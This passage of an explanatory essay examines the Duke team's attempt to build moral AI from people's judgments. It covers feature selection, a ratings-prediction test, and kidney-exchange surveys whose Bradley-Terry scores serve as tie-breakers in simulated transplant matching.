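Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think people are better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each one matters. Asking people for these weights directly could avoid some of the guessing, but the two prefer to construct cases in which the features conflict and infer the weights from people's verdicts. To check the result, they suggest training the program on, say, 90 percent of the cases and testing it on the other 10 percent. If researchers revise the program after seeing its mistakes, they need new cases for the next test.

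### Where the features were to come from

Some features are easy to list within a single application. For kidney allocation, Conitzer and colleagues suggested the chance that a patient's body will reject the organ and how urgently the patient needs it. Even here they were unsure which other features to include, and asked whether it matters that one patient has made a large donation to medical research.

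The team preferred abstract features because these can carry over from one domain to another. A program that has learned how people weigh a broken promise could apply this wherever people make promises, whereas learning how they weigh organ rejection wouldn't help it judge car crashes. The team hoped to take such features from existing lists. One was moral foundations theory, in which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph trace moral intuitions to five concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Later researchers added to these foundations and subdivided some of them. Another was the philosopher Bernard Gert's long list of morally relevant features, meant for people deciding whether they may break a moral rule. Gert held that they should first describe the act by its relevant features, and then compare what would happen if everyone knew that such acts were allowed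 with what would happen if everyone knew they were prohibited.

Haidt and Joseph wanted their list to explain people's intuitions, while Gert wanted his to set out how thoughtful people justify a decision. The difference matters most for purity. In a survey that Sinnott-Armstrong helped to design, participants thought it about as wrong for a family to eat their dead pet dog as for a woman to throw a stapler at a colleague. A program needs something like purity to predict the judgment about the dog, but someone who considers disgust a poor moral reason would not want a machine to act on it.

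Abstract features also require the researcher to make moral judgments herself, a drawback the framework paper does not discuss. She can look up a patient's age, but she has to judge whether an allocation is "fair" before she can record it. The more general the feature, the more of the moral question she has to settle before the program starts.

By 2021, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had proposed a different way to collect features. For each area of life, they would ask people to describe its moral problems and say which features matter. The researchers would then edit the answers and use lists such as Gert's to fill gaps. The same procedure can therefore be used for kidneys and, say, military decisions, but the features have to be gathered again. This is more practical than the 2017 plan, but it gives up much of the common moral vocabulary that the team had hoped to supply.

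Others have kept looking for general features. The research group Clearer Thinking described a large set of scenarios by 15 moral dimensions and fitted a small linear model, similar to the points system above, to each participant's ratings. The group found the dimensions "quite predictive" of moral judgments in the United States. In *Morality is Contextual* (2025), a program first groups scenarios by how people judged them. A language model then proposes yes-or-no features that distinguish the groups, such as whether the victim consented, and the program learns a weight for each. This is still the feature-and-label method, but a machine now does some of the work that the Duke team expected to do by hand.

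### Wrong, how wrong, and how likely

The example used only the verdicts "wrong" and "not wrong". Conitzer and colleagues also considered predicting how wrong an act is, or how probable it is that the act is wrong. An act can rate high on one measure and low on the other. Nearly everyone might agree that a small lie is slightly wrong, while a person might think there is a one-in-ten chance that eating meat is extremely wrong. If the lie has a wrongness of 1 and eating meat would have a wrongness of 10, multiplying each by its probability gives roughly 1 for both, but whether a machine should therefore treat them alike is a further moral question.

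If 70 percent of participants call an act wrong, a program can learn that the next participant has about a 70 percent chance of calling it wrong. That is different from the probability that the act really is wrong. To estimate the second probability, the researchers need an assumption about how reliable people's moral judgments are, which the verdicts alone do not provide.

Whichever of these the program predicts, Conitzer and colleagues wanted it to be interpretable, so that people could see how it reached an answer. Their reason was that ethics often requires us to explain why an act is right, as well as to do it. An example in their slides shows another benefit, perhaps unintentionally. A decision tree sorts eight people into "yes" and "no" by checking whether they have an address, a criminal record and an income. It gets all eight right, but it checks income only for people with an address.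 Somebody with no record and no income would therefore get a yes without an address but a no with one. The address check is also unnecessary, since the other two checks sort all eight people correctly. Anyone who reads the tree can find this flaw, which would be much harder to find in a large neural network.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) presents interpretable models of individual people's kidney decisions. These models were at least as accurate as a range of standard methods, including neural networks and random forests, which is some evidence against the assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate.

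### The 55 percent test

By September 2016 the team had tested how well a program could predict moral ratings. According to Kumar, the test used data that members of the group had already gathered for the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a set of 132 one-sentence scenarios, including the stapler scenario, published in 2015. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong".

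The team borrowed its methods from recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. *Predictive accuracy of recommender algorithms* (2024) illustrates the user-based kind with Alice, who has not yet rated the film *Scarface*. The program finds other users whose past ratings resemble hers and, because they disliked the film, predicts that she will too. An item-based program usually finds films that users tend to rate similarly to *Scarface* and predicts Alice's rating from the ones she gave those films. In the Duke test, people rated the wrongness of scenarios instead of their enjoyment of films.

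The best method predicted the exact rating 55 percent of the time. Kumar compares this with the 20 percent a program would get by guessing at random among five ratings. That is a very low baseline, because people do not use the ratings equally often. If 35 percent of ratings were "very wrong", for instance, a program that always gave this answer would score 35 percent without learning anything about the scenarios.

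A fairer comparison would use other people's ratings of each scenario. The program could predict the scenario's average rating, rounded to the nearest point, or its most common rating, which by definition gives the most exact matches of any single answer. This would be very easy for 16 of the 132 scenarios, which describe harmless oddities such as drinking a cup of coffee with a spoon. Their average wrongness was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, so roughly 80 percent or more of their ratings must have been zero. If the team's test included these scenarios, a program could get about 10 of its 55 percentage points by predicting zero for each one.

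Kumar gives no result for either baseline, and searches found no later publication of the test, so it is unclear whether the program learned anything about how people's moral views differ or mostly learned which acts people in general consider worse. Counting only exact matches is also crude, because a prediction of "very wrong" counts as a miss whether the participant answered "extremely wrong" or "not at all wrong".

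Even a much better score would have given only limited support to the framework paper's method. User-based filtering uses only the pattern of ratings, not the content of the scenarios, so it can't judge a dilemma that nobody has rated. The team hoped to interpret the features its algorithm had generated to make predictions, and perhaps to find new principles behind people's judgments, but it was still working on this when Kumar wrote. The scenarios were also not well suited to learning how people weigh conflicting features. Their designers had tried to make each moral violation concern only one foundation, which helps psychologists study loyalty separately from fairness, but a program that has to decide between the two needs cases that involve both.

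### Combining the two routes

Conitzer and colleagues thought machine learning and game theory could be combined. For example, the 2008 solution concept's assessment of player 2 in the trust game could be one of the features used by a machine learning program, which would learn from people's judgments how much weight to give it.

The program's mistakes could in turn improve the theory. If it wrongly predicted that people would condemn player 2 for keeping money he received by accident, the researchers would have evidence that their concept needs to include intentions. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but no published study has turned up in which the team tried it.

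The two routes resemble the standard top-down and bottom-up approaches in machine ethics, the field that tries to automate moral reasoning. In *Automating Moral Reasoning*, Slavkovik (2022) explains that top-down designers choose a moral theory and build a machine to follow it, while bottom-up designers have the machine learn right and wrong from examples or experience. A top-down machine is easier to test because designers can check its behavior against the theory. But they have to choose a theory, and every major theory handles some cases badly. Bottom-up designers avoid that choice but need reliable examples, which are expensive to produce, and must decide who supplies them. The machine may also learn immoral behavior. Slavkovik's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users to post offensive messages.

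Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call the feature-and-label method a hybrid, because people choose the features and the machine learns how to use them. They contrast it with a purely bottom-up design, in which perhaps 1,000 people each describe 100 moral problems in their own words and then judge 100 problems written by others. This would produce 100,000 descriptions but, on average, only one outside judgment of each. The program would also have to treat every word, even "a" and "the", as a possible clue. Choosing features in advance greatly reduces the data the program needs, but it brings back some of the choices that bottom-up design was supposed to avoid.

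### Can a learner be better than its teachers?

In 2014, the computer scientists Swarat Chaudhuri and Moshe Vardi raised the worry that a program trained to copy people's moral judgments might be unable to improve on them. The Duke team expected individual mistakes to cancel out when a program combines many people's views.

A program that learned to predict the majority's moral verdict could be far more reliable than any one of the people who trained it. Suppose a moral question has a correct answer, and 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of getting it right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. With 11 people, it would be right about 75 percent of the time.

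The result depends heavily on people's errors being independent, though. Suppose that each person has a 65 percent chance of being right on four-fifths of questions, but a shared prejudice lowers this to 40 percent on the other fifth. Each person is still right 60 percent of the time overall. The majority of 101 people will be right on almost all of the first group but only about 2 percent of the second, or about 80 percent of all questions. Adding participants would not help, because the majority would be wrong even more often where the prejudice applies. People who grow up in the same society probably share many moral mistakes, so the second calculation seems closer to the team's situation.

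A program can also depart from its examples by choosing a simple rule that fits nearly all of them and treating the remaining verdicts as errors. This is useful if a participant was tired or misread the question. But an unusual verdict may reflect a real exception, such as the parent convicted of child abuse. The program cannot distinguish errors from exceptions using only the verdicts.

The team hoped that machine learning could reveal unnoticed moral principles. It could do so if a program found that many separate verdicts follow from one rule that people accept when they see it. The program could just as easily find that participants are kinder to attractive people. Both would be discoveries about how we judge, and we would have to decide which to adopt as a principle and which to correct. The team added, reasonably, that moral AI was at an early stage and that even matching human judgment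 would be a great accomplishment.

### From prediction to justification

A deeper problem with learning from verdicts is that predicting that people will call an act wrong does not establish that it is wrong. In the 2016 interview that Kumar reproduces, Conitzer said that if the team became very good at predicting people's ethical decisions, "we could make those decisions ourselves in the form of the computer program". But a program that perfectly predicted the answers to a survey from a hundred years ago, Conitzer's own example, would have reproduced the racism and sexism of the time.

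Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept that predicting people's actual moral judgments is not enough. They propose predicting what people would say if they were ideal observers, meaning informed, rational and impartial, and treating the result as evidence, but not proof, of what is right. Their approach follows an argument by the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall, who claimed in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it, and they cite a 1976 study as confirming this.

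They suggest several ways to make such predictions. Researchers could give participants different amounts of information and measure how their verdicts change. To detect confusion, they could describe two patients by three, six or nine features and see whether a participant suddenly gives one feature great weight when there are many. However, confusion may be hard to distinguish from a sensible response to context. To reduce bias, they could leave out race, religion and other features that participants themselves think should not count. Even then, a feature such as a postal code can reveal a patient's likely race or wealth, so the researchers would also have to compare how often otherwise similar patients from different groups get a kidney.

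These corrections address a serious part of the objection, since people generally agree that ignorance, confusion and favoritism make judgments worse. The program would hold people to standards they already accept, but this limits how far it can correct them. If researchers had asked white Americans in 1916 which features should not affect a moral decision, many would not have listed race. Better information would have changed some minds, because racists often relied on false factual beliefs, but it might not have changed enough of them. A person today may know exactly how farmers treat pigs and still think it acceptable. To call that judgment mistaken, we need a moral argument as well as a better prediction. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledged in 2021 that they had not tested all of their proposed corrections.

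## Why kidneys, and how were people's judgments collected?

To test learning from people's verdicts, the Duke team needed a moral decision that software was already making or soon would be. Conitzer and colleagues had mentioned two in the framework paper, car crashes and kidney allocation. Other researchers were already studying cars. Freedman's 2017 undergraduate thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, describes the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people had chosen whom a car should hit. An earlier survey had found that people thought one rule for cars was morally best but would rather drive a car that followed a different rule.

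Kidney exchange was less famous. People whose kidneys fail need either dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood, or a transplant, which usually works better. In January 2016, more than 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney from a dead donor, and about 3,000 more joined the list each month. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. Since 2004, two such pairs have been able to swap, so that donor A gives a kidney to patient B and donor B gives one to patient A. Three or four pairs can also swap in a circle. Exchanges rarely allow longer circles, because surgeons have to do all the operations at the same time so that no donor can back out once his own friend or relative has a kidney.

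Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands already used algorithms from AI research to choose the swaps. A person could not do this well, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of pairs. Once an exchange allows swaps among three pairs, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

These algorithms already contained value judgments. Most exchanges gave each possible transplant a weight. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) complain in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* that committees often chose these weights in an opaque and ad hoc way. Under the US policy, for example, the weights depended partly on which hospital had registered a pair and whether the patient had ever donated an organ.

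Kidneys also suited the feature-and-label method because a researcher can describe a patient by a short list of features, whereas a crash involves speeds, positions on the road and guesses about who will survive. Freedman also points out that carmakers or even individual drivers could each choose their own rule, but a national exchange needs a single policy, so somebody has to combine many people's judgments into one.

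Freedman and colleagues give three reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. There may be no time to ask a person, as when a car is about to crash. Each decision may be too small to bother anyone with, although the total effect is large, as when choosing which advertisements people see online. Or the decision may be tied to a calculation that is too hard for people, as in kidney exchange.

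A hard calculation is a weaker reason than a lack of time for letting a machine make a moral decision, though, because a committee can decide in advance how much a patient's age should count and leave only the search to the computer. Exchanges were already doing roughly this, so the kidney study was mainly about finding a better way to set the weights. The team argued that AI researchers should help with this because they have technical insights and are responsible for understanding the consequences.

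### Which features should count?

The team ran its surveys between fall 2016 and summer 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For the first survey, it paid 100 people $0.85 each. They read a short description of the waiting list and imagined that a country was writing a new policy for it. Then they listed at least four factors that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and at least four that it ought not to, with a reason for each. The team asked participants to supply the factors in order to limit the influence of its own views.

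Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and kept eight. They dropped factors that the algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and factors that more people wanted to exclude than include. They dropped race because most participants considered it unacceptable.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behavior (such as diet and drug use) | 53 | 5 |
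| General health (apart from kidney disease) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The team kept only the first three because mentions dropped sharply after that, from 44 to 18. This also kept the next survey short. Three features with two values each make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, while a fourth feature would have made 16 kinds and 120 pairs.

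However, the number of mentions shows what came to mind, not how much people thought it mattered. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that 30 people might have said yes if asked directly about criminal records, but that few thought of them in a survey about health policy.

The instructions also gave age as an example of a factor that some people might list, which the team admits probably raised the number of people who listed it. The team chose age because people had often mentioned it in informal trials and because the existing allocation policy used it to some extent. The example appeared in both questions, once as a factor to include and once as a factor to leave out. Since 80 people included age and only 10 excluded it, most participants probably thought it should count, even if fewer would have mentioned it unprompted.

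### Twenty-eight choices

For the second survey, the team gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. The younger patients were 30 rather than 20 so that the heavy drinkers among them would not be breaking the law. The team specified that the patients drank this much before their diagnosis, because drinking afterward disqualifies a patient from the waiting list.

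The team paid 289 new participants $1 each. It told them that a kidney had become available and that they had to give it to one of two patients. Both patients were compatible with the kidney, came from the same neighborhood and had joined the waiting list at the same time. Every participant judged all 28 pairs in random order, which produced 8,092 choices. The patients had arbitrary initials such as "W.A." instead of numbers, and half the participants saw each pair in reverse order. This made little difference to the results.

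The table shows how often participants chose each kind of patient when that patient appeared in a comparison. The team calculated the scores in the last two columns from these choices.

| Patient | Chosen | Direct score | Feature-based score (reordered) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.132 |
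| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 23.7% | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Freedman's thesis includes the raw counts for every pair, which are more informative than the averages. When two patients differed in only one feature, 92 to 95 percent of people chose the 30-year-old, 93 to 97 percent chose the light drinker, and 89 to 91 percent chose the patient without cancer.

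People disagreed much more when the features conflicted. For example, 201 of the 289 participants preferred a young light drinker with cancer to a young heavy drinker without it. When neither patient had cancer, 180 preferred a young heavy drinker to an old light drinker. Freedman concludes that age mattered most to participants, then drinking, then cancer.

It is hard to explain why fourteen people gave the kidney to the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer instead of the 30-year-old with neither problem. A few may have had a principle in mind, but the fastest participant finished the survey in a minute and a half, so some people were probably clicking without thinking.

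### Turning choices into scores

The team converted the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. Each kind of patient i has a positive score pᵢ, and the probability that a participant chooses i over j is

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

A computer then looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients and 100 participants for each pair. Suppose 63 people choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. Only the ratios between scores matter, so a's score can be set at 1. The best scores for b and c are then 0.57 and 0.40. With these scores, the model predicts that a beats b with a probability of 1 / 1.57, or about 64 percent. It predicts 71 percent for a over c and 59 percent for b over c. The predictions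 do not match the data exactly because the model has only two adjustable numbers to fit three percentages.

These scores mostly measure how much people agree about which patient to save, rather than the moral value of saving each one. If everyone slightly preferred a 30-year-old to a 31-year-old, the model would give the 30-year-old an enormously higher score. In the survey, the top patient's score was more than four times the next one's, but the team did not think saving the top patient was four times as important.

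The model also fits some of the choices badly. It predicts that 66 percent of people would choose a 70-year-old light drinker without cancer over a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer, but 151 of 289 participants (52 percent) chose the younger patient. The error arises because a score reflects all seven of a patient's comparisons. The older patient had easy wins against the three other 70-year-olds, who were worse in at least one respect and better in none, while the younger patient had only one such comparison.

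If the team had ranked patients by majority vote in each pair, every 30-year-old would have come before every 70-year-old. A margin as small as 13 votes could reverse in another sample, but the choice of statistical method still decided which of these two patients ranked higher.

### Scores from the features alone

The "direct" scores treat the eight kinds of patient as unrelated. The team also fitted a version of the model that builds each score from the three features (which the team calls attributes) plus a random error for each kind of patient. The features' contributions add up on a logarithmic scale, so each unfavorable feature multiplies a patient's score by a fixed fraction.

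The feature-based scores seem to be in the wrong rows in both the 2018 conference paper and the 2020 journal article. As printed, a 30-year-old has a score of 0.132 with cancer, 0.291 with heavy drinking, and 0.089 with both, but the score for both should be the product of the other two, 0.038. This column probably follows the numbers the team had assigned to the patients, while the rest of the table is in order of popularity.

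On that reading, being 70 multiplies a score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132 and cancer by 0.291, and these multipliers are multiplied together for any combination. It also predicts that 69 percent of participants would choose the young patient with cancer over the young heavy drinker, close to the actual 70 percent, while the printed order predicts 31 percent. This reading is inferred from the numbers and is not the team's own correction, but it is hard to see how the printed order could be right. The mistake would not affect the team's simulations, which used the direct scores.

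After the column is reordered, three multipliers come close to reproducing all the direct scores. For these features, a simple points system captures most of the group's choices, and there is little sign that drinking counts differently for the old and the young. This doesn't show that any individual participant reasoned that way.

The study also did not test the program on new scenarios, a step that Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence* lists as part of the method. Participants had already judged every possible pair, so the model only had to summarize their answers.

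### Who answered, and what they could not say

The journal article calls the participants "very diverse", and their ages and political views did vary widely. Freedman is more critical in the thesis, noting that almost half were between 26 and 35, almost three-quarters were white, and all had the skills and free time to do paid tasks online. The near absence of 70-year-olds is a particular problem for a survey about whether 70-year-olds should get kidneys.

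Each feature had only two values, so nobody can tell from the results how people would choose between patients aged 45 and 55. They might care about every year, or only about whether a patient is old. The participants also had no medical advice. Freedman and colleagues note that people who make such judgments in practice should be able to ask an expert about the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Without that advice, participants may have judged the same patient differently because they made different assumptions about whether the cancer would return.

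The survey scenario also differed from its intended use. Participants chose between patients on a waiting list for a stranger's kidney, but the team applied their answers to an exchange, in which each patient brings a donor. People may think that a patient whose friend is giving up a kidney has a stronger claim to one in return, but participants had no way to express this view in the survey.

The team left race out of the descriptions but accepts that hidden bias could remain. Skin cancer, for example, is much more common among white people, so a rule that counts it against patients would affect racial groups differently. Freedman thought that "morality is not determined by popular vote", so a real system would need separate supervision to stop it from copying people's prejudices.

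For these reasons the team advised against using its weights in a real exchange. It called the study a proof of concept and wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part in any serious version. It also said that medical training does not seem especially helpful for deciding whether it should matter that a patient has small children.

### Should it matter whose fault the illness is?

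The preference for light drinkers has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have expected a heavy drinker to damage a new kidney, or they may have thought that someone who had helped to cause his own illness deserved the kidney less. The original survey could not distinguish between these explanations.

Members of the Duke team later ran two experiments on this question, again with Mechanical Turk workers. In the first, 188 participants considered a patient who had not received a kidney because of drug abuse, heavy drinking, smoking or unhealthy eating. They rated how responsible the patient was for the behavior, for the disease, and for not getting the kidney. If the patient had stopped the behavior after diagnosis, the average rating for not getting the kidney was 0.79 points lower on a five-point scale. The other two ratings hardly changed, which makes sense because stopping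 later cannot alter what the patient had already done.

To remove concern about the future, the researchers told the 445 participants in the second experiment that the patient had stopped the habit, was unlikely to relapse, and had the same prospects as another patient who had never had it. Participants could give the kidney to either patient or decide at random. The researchers also varied what the patients had known about the risk to their kidneys.

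| What the patients knew about the risk | Gave kidney to the rival (average) | Rating of patient's fault for not getting it (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They knew | 71% | 5.13 |
| They did not know but could easily have found out | 70% | 4.77 |
| They did not know and could not easily have found out | 62% | 4.57 |

Most participants therefore held the past against the patient even when it made no difference to the future. Oddly, the table also shows that judgments of fault depended mainly on whether the patient knew the risk, while decisions about the kidney depended on whether the patient could easily have known it. A program trained on people's statements about fault might therefore predict their decisions poorly. Even patients who could not easily have known the risk lost the kidney 62 percent of the time, which suggests that many participants were responding to something other than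 negligence, perhaps a dislike of the habits themselves.

A common objection is that doctors cannot find out enough about a patient's past to judge fault, and that nobody should be denied a kidney on such grounds without a hearing. The researchers replied that choosing between patients is not a punishment. Nobody proposed refusing a heavy drinker a kidney that no one else needed, and a doctor can prefer another patient without condemning the drinker. The researchers suggested a general policy that presumes patients are responsible but lets them argue for an exception.

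This is a better answer to the charge of punishment than to the practical worry. Patients with the best excuses, such as those who became addicted very young, may also be the least able to argue their case.

Between 20 and 37 percent of participants chose to decide at random, depending on the habit and what the patients knew. The original kidney survey didn't offer this option, so anyone who thought two patients had an equal claim still had to pick one, and the model treated that choice as a preference.

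### From kidneys to ventilators

The COVID-19 pandemic led the researchers to study another scarce resource, ventilators, which help patients breathe. Hospitals feared running out of them and had to plan for triage, which means deciding who gets treatment when there is not enough for everyone. In *Which factors should be included in triage?* (2020), Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, presented hypothetical triage dilemmas to members of the British public.

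Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, repeated the open question from the kidney study with 525 people in the United Kingdom, sampled to match the population in age and gender. People again listed age most often as something to consider (81 percent), followed by general health (73 percent) and the prospect of recovery (72 percent). As in the kidney study, age was the example in the instructions. The factors people most often wanted to leave out were race (56 percent), gender (45 percent) and economic status (41 percent). Ten people refused to name any factor that should count, and five of them said that picking one would be unfair or discriminatory.

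Unlike in the kidney study, the researchers then asked a new group of 505 participants to rate 30 features directly, from −3 (strongly against giving the patient a ventilator) to +3 (strongly in favor). Some features mattered to far more people than the answers to the open question had suggested. Only 3 percent of the first group had mentioned pregnancy, but 86 percent of the second group counted it in a patient's favor. Having dependents, which the kidney team had cut from its list after 18 mentions, counted in a patient's favor for 57 percent. This is fairly strong evidence that a cut-off based on mentions can remove features that people care about.

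The participants mostly agreed with the British Medical Association, which advised doctors to aim for the greatest medical benefit. But they also wanted some factors outside its guidance to count against patients. The lowest average rating, −0.65, was for having committed a violent crime, followed by −0.41 for catching the virus by taking needless risks. A nonviolent crime made almost no difference. So the kidney survey's "criminal record" category probably combined two features that people treat differently.

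The most surprising result concerned age. Only 21 percent of the second group thought that being older should count against a patient, and the average rating slightly favored the older patient. In the kidney survey, at least 92 percent had chosen the 30-year-old when the patients were otherwise alike. Part of the difference may come from the two countries, or from the treatments, since a young patient can expect more years of use from a kidney. The form of the question probably matters too, because people rating ventilator patients could answer that age should not count, while people choosing between kidney patients had to use age when nothing else distinguished the patients.

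## What changed when the judgments were put into the matching algorithm?

The kidney survey ranked eight kinds of patient, but an exchange chooses a whole set of swaps at once. A patient can get a kidney only if somebody in the same set can use her donor's. Freedman and colleagues used the ranking only at the end, to choose between sets of swaps that produce the same number of transplants.

### How an exchange chooses its swaps

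The standard model is a compatibility graph, a network in which each point stands for a patient and her donor. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, is a possible swap.

Many exchanges also use chains, which start with an altruistic donor who gives a kidney without asking for one in return. The recipient's own donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. The operations do not have to happen at the same time, because each patient gets a kidney before their donor gives one. If a donor backs out, the next patient misses out on that kidney but still has a donor to offer. To handle chains and cycles with the same mathematics, programmers treat the altruist as a pair with an imaginary patient, who could accept any kidney but does not need one.

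The computer then considers every cycle and chain up to a permitted length. For each one, c, it sets a variable x_c to 1 if it chooses c and to 0 if it does not. If n_c is the number of transplants in c, the problem is to

maximize Σ n_c · x_c,

on the condition that, for every pair, the x_c of all the cycles and chains containing that pair add up to at most 1. The condition stops the computer from using the same donor twice. Mathematicians call this an integer program, because the variables must be whole numbers. Real exchanges usually replace n_c with the sum of their weights for the transplants in c, but the Duke team's baseline counted all transplants equally.

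### Scores as a tie-breaker

The team's revised algorithm solves the problem twice. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q, using only medical compatibility. It then maximizes the total score of the patients who get transplants, while requiring at least Q transplants. Since no solution can contain more than Q, the scores only decide between solutions with exactly Q transplants.

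The team gives an example with three patient-donor pairs. In the first, the patient has blood type A and the donor has type B. In the other two, the patient has type B and the donor has type A. Type A patients cannot take type B kidneys, or the reverse, so the first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. Either swap produces two transplants, and the ordinary algorithm picks one arbitrarily, depending on details of the software. Suppose both type B patients are light drinkers. One is 30, has cancer in remission and has a score of 0.236. The other is 70, does not have cancer and has a score of 0.070. The type A patient gets a kidney either way, so her score makes no difference, and the revised algorithm chooses the swap that includes the 30-year-old.

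A second example has four pairs. A type O kidney can go to patients of any blood type, a type A kidney to patients with type A or AB, and a type AB kidney only to patients with type AB.

| Pair | Patient's type | Donor's type | Pairs whose patient could take the kidney |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | AB | O | 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2 | O | A | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | A | AB | 1 |
| 4 | O | AB | 1 |

Pairs 1, 2 and 3 can swap in a circle, producing three transplants, while pairs 1 and 4 can swap directly, producing two. Only one of these swaps can happen, because both use the donor from pair 1. Q is 3, so the algorithm chooses the circle whatever the scores are. Suppose the patient in pair 4 is of the top-ranked kind, with a score of 1, and the patients in pairs 2 and 3 are of the bottom-ranked kind, with scores of 0.003 each. The direct swap would have a much higher total score, but the algorithm doesn't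 consider it in the second step.

Freedman and colleagues limited the scores in this way because survey participants had only compared one patient with one other. The team therefore had no evidence about choices between groups, such as whether two patients of a popular kind should come before three of a less popular kind.

The scores were also a poor guide to such choices, because they mostly measure agreement rather than importance. Using them as weights in the first step would have made one patient of the top-ranked kind count for more than four of the second-ranked kind, or more than 361 of the bottom-ranked kind, which hardly anyone who took the survey would have accepted.

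The rule that more transplants always come first is also a moral judgment, and it came from the team, not the participants. Most people would probably agree with it in most cases, but someone who cares about years of life could reasonably prefer one transplant for a 30-year-old to two for patients who are likely to die soon.

### Five simulated years

The team tested the revised algorithm on a simulated exchange. Each day some incompatible pairs joined the pool and others left, and the algorithm matched as many of the rest as it could. Each match had a 50 percent chance of going ahead, because many real matches fail at the last minute, for example when a surgeon rejects the organ. The team used data from the pool of a national US exchange to model the simulated population where it could, and data on the US population otherwise. It ran each algorithm 20 times, each time for five simulated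 years.

Both algorithms matched about 61.7 percent of the pairs. Their rates could have differed, even though both always found the largest number of transplants available on a given day. Choosing different patients one day changes who remains in the pool, which could have made later matches easier or harder to find.

The ordinary algorithm matched every kind of patient about equally often. The revised algorithm matched the top-ranked kind, 30-year-old light drinkers without cancer, nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind, 70-year-old heavy drinkers with cancer. The three highest-ranked kinds were matched substantially more often than before, and the three lowest-ranked substantially less often. The overall rate was the same, so the scores changed which patients received transplants without changing the total number. The simulation did not measure how long the patients lived afterward.

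Nearly all of this effect fell on what economists call underdemanded pairs, in which the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. A type O patient can take only a type O kidney, and a type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. Exchanges are also short of type O donors, because a type O donor can usually give directly to a friend or relative. He joins only if something other than blood type prevents this, such as antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack his kidney.

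Many hard-to-match patients therefore compete for a few kidneys, and the algorithm often has to choose between two who could fill the same place in a swap. The patient who isn't chosen may keep losing to new arrivals with higher scores. Easier-to-match pairs have many more opportunities, so a patient who loses a tie one day will probably get a match soon. In the simulation, both algorithms matched these pairs at roughly equal rates, whatever the patient's age, drinking or history of cancer.

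The team did not say whether this result counts for or against using such scores. On one view it is reassuring, because people's moral preferences have an effect only where there are too few kidneys to go around. But it also means that heavy drinking may greatly reduce the chance of a transplant for a patient with type O blood, while barely affecting it for a patient with type A blood and a type B donor. Survey participants who thought drinking should count would probably not have wanted its importance to depend on blood type.

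### Do the sizes of the scores matter?

To test whether the large gaps between the scores affected the results, the team replaced them with scores in the same order that fell in steps of 0.001, from 1 for the top-ranked kind of patient to 0.993 for the lowest. The algorithm matched each kind of patient about as often as before. Other sets of scores that kept the order gave similar results.

The sizes of the scores can matter in principle. Suppose a pair could complete a three-way swap with either one patient of the top-ranked kind and one of the bottom-ranked kind, or two patients of the second-ranked kind. Both swaps produce three transplants, so the choice between them depends on the scores.

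| The other two patients in the swap | Total with original scores | Total with even scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One top-ranked, one bottom-ranked | 1 + 0.003 = 1.003 | 1 + 0.993 = 1.993 |
| Two second-ranked | 0.236 + 0.236 = 0.472 | 0.999 + 0.999 = 1.998 |

The original scores favor the first swap and the even scores favor the second. Choices like this must have been uncommon in the simulation or roughly cancelled out. Often a tie requires choosing between just two patients, as in the example with three pairs, and then only which patient ranks higher matters.

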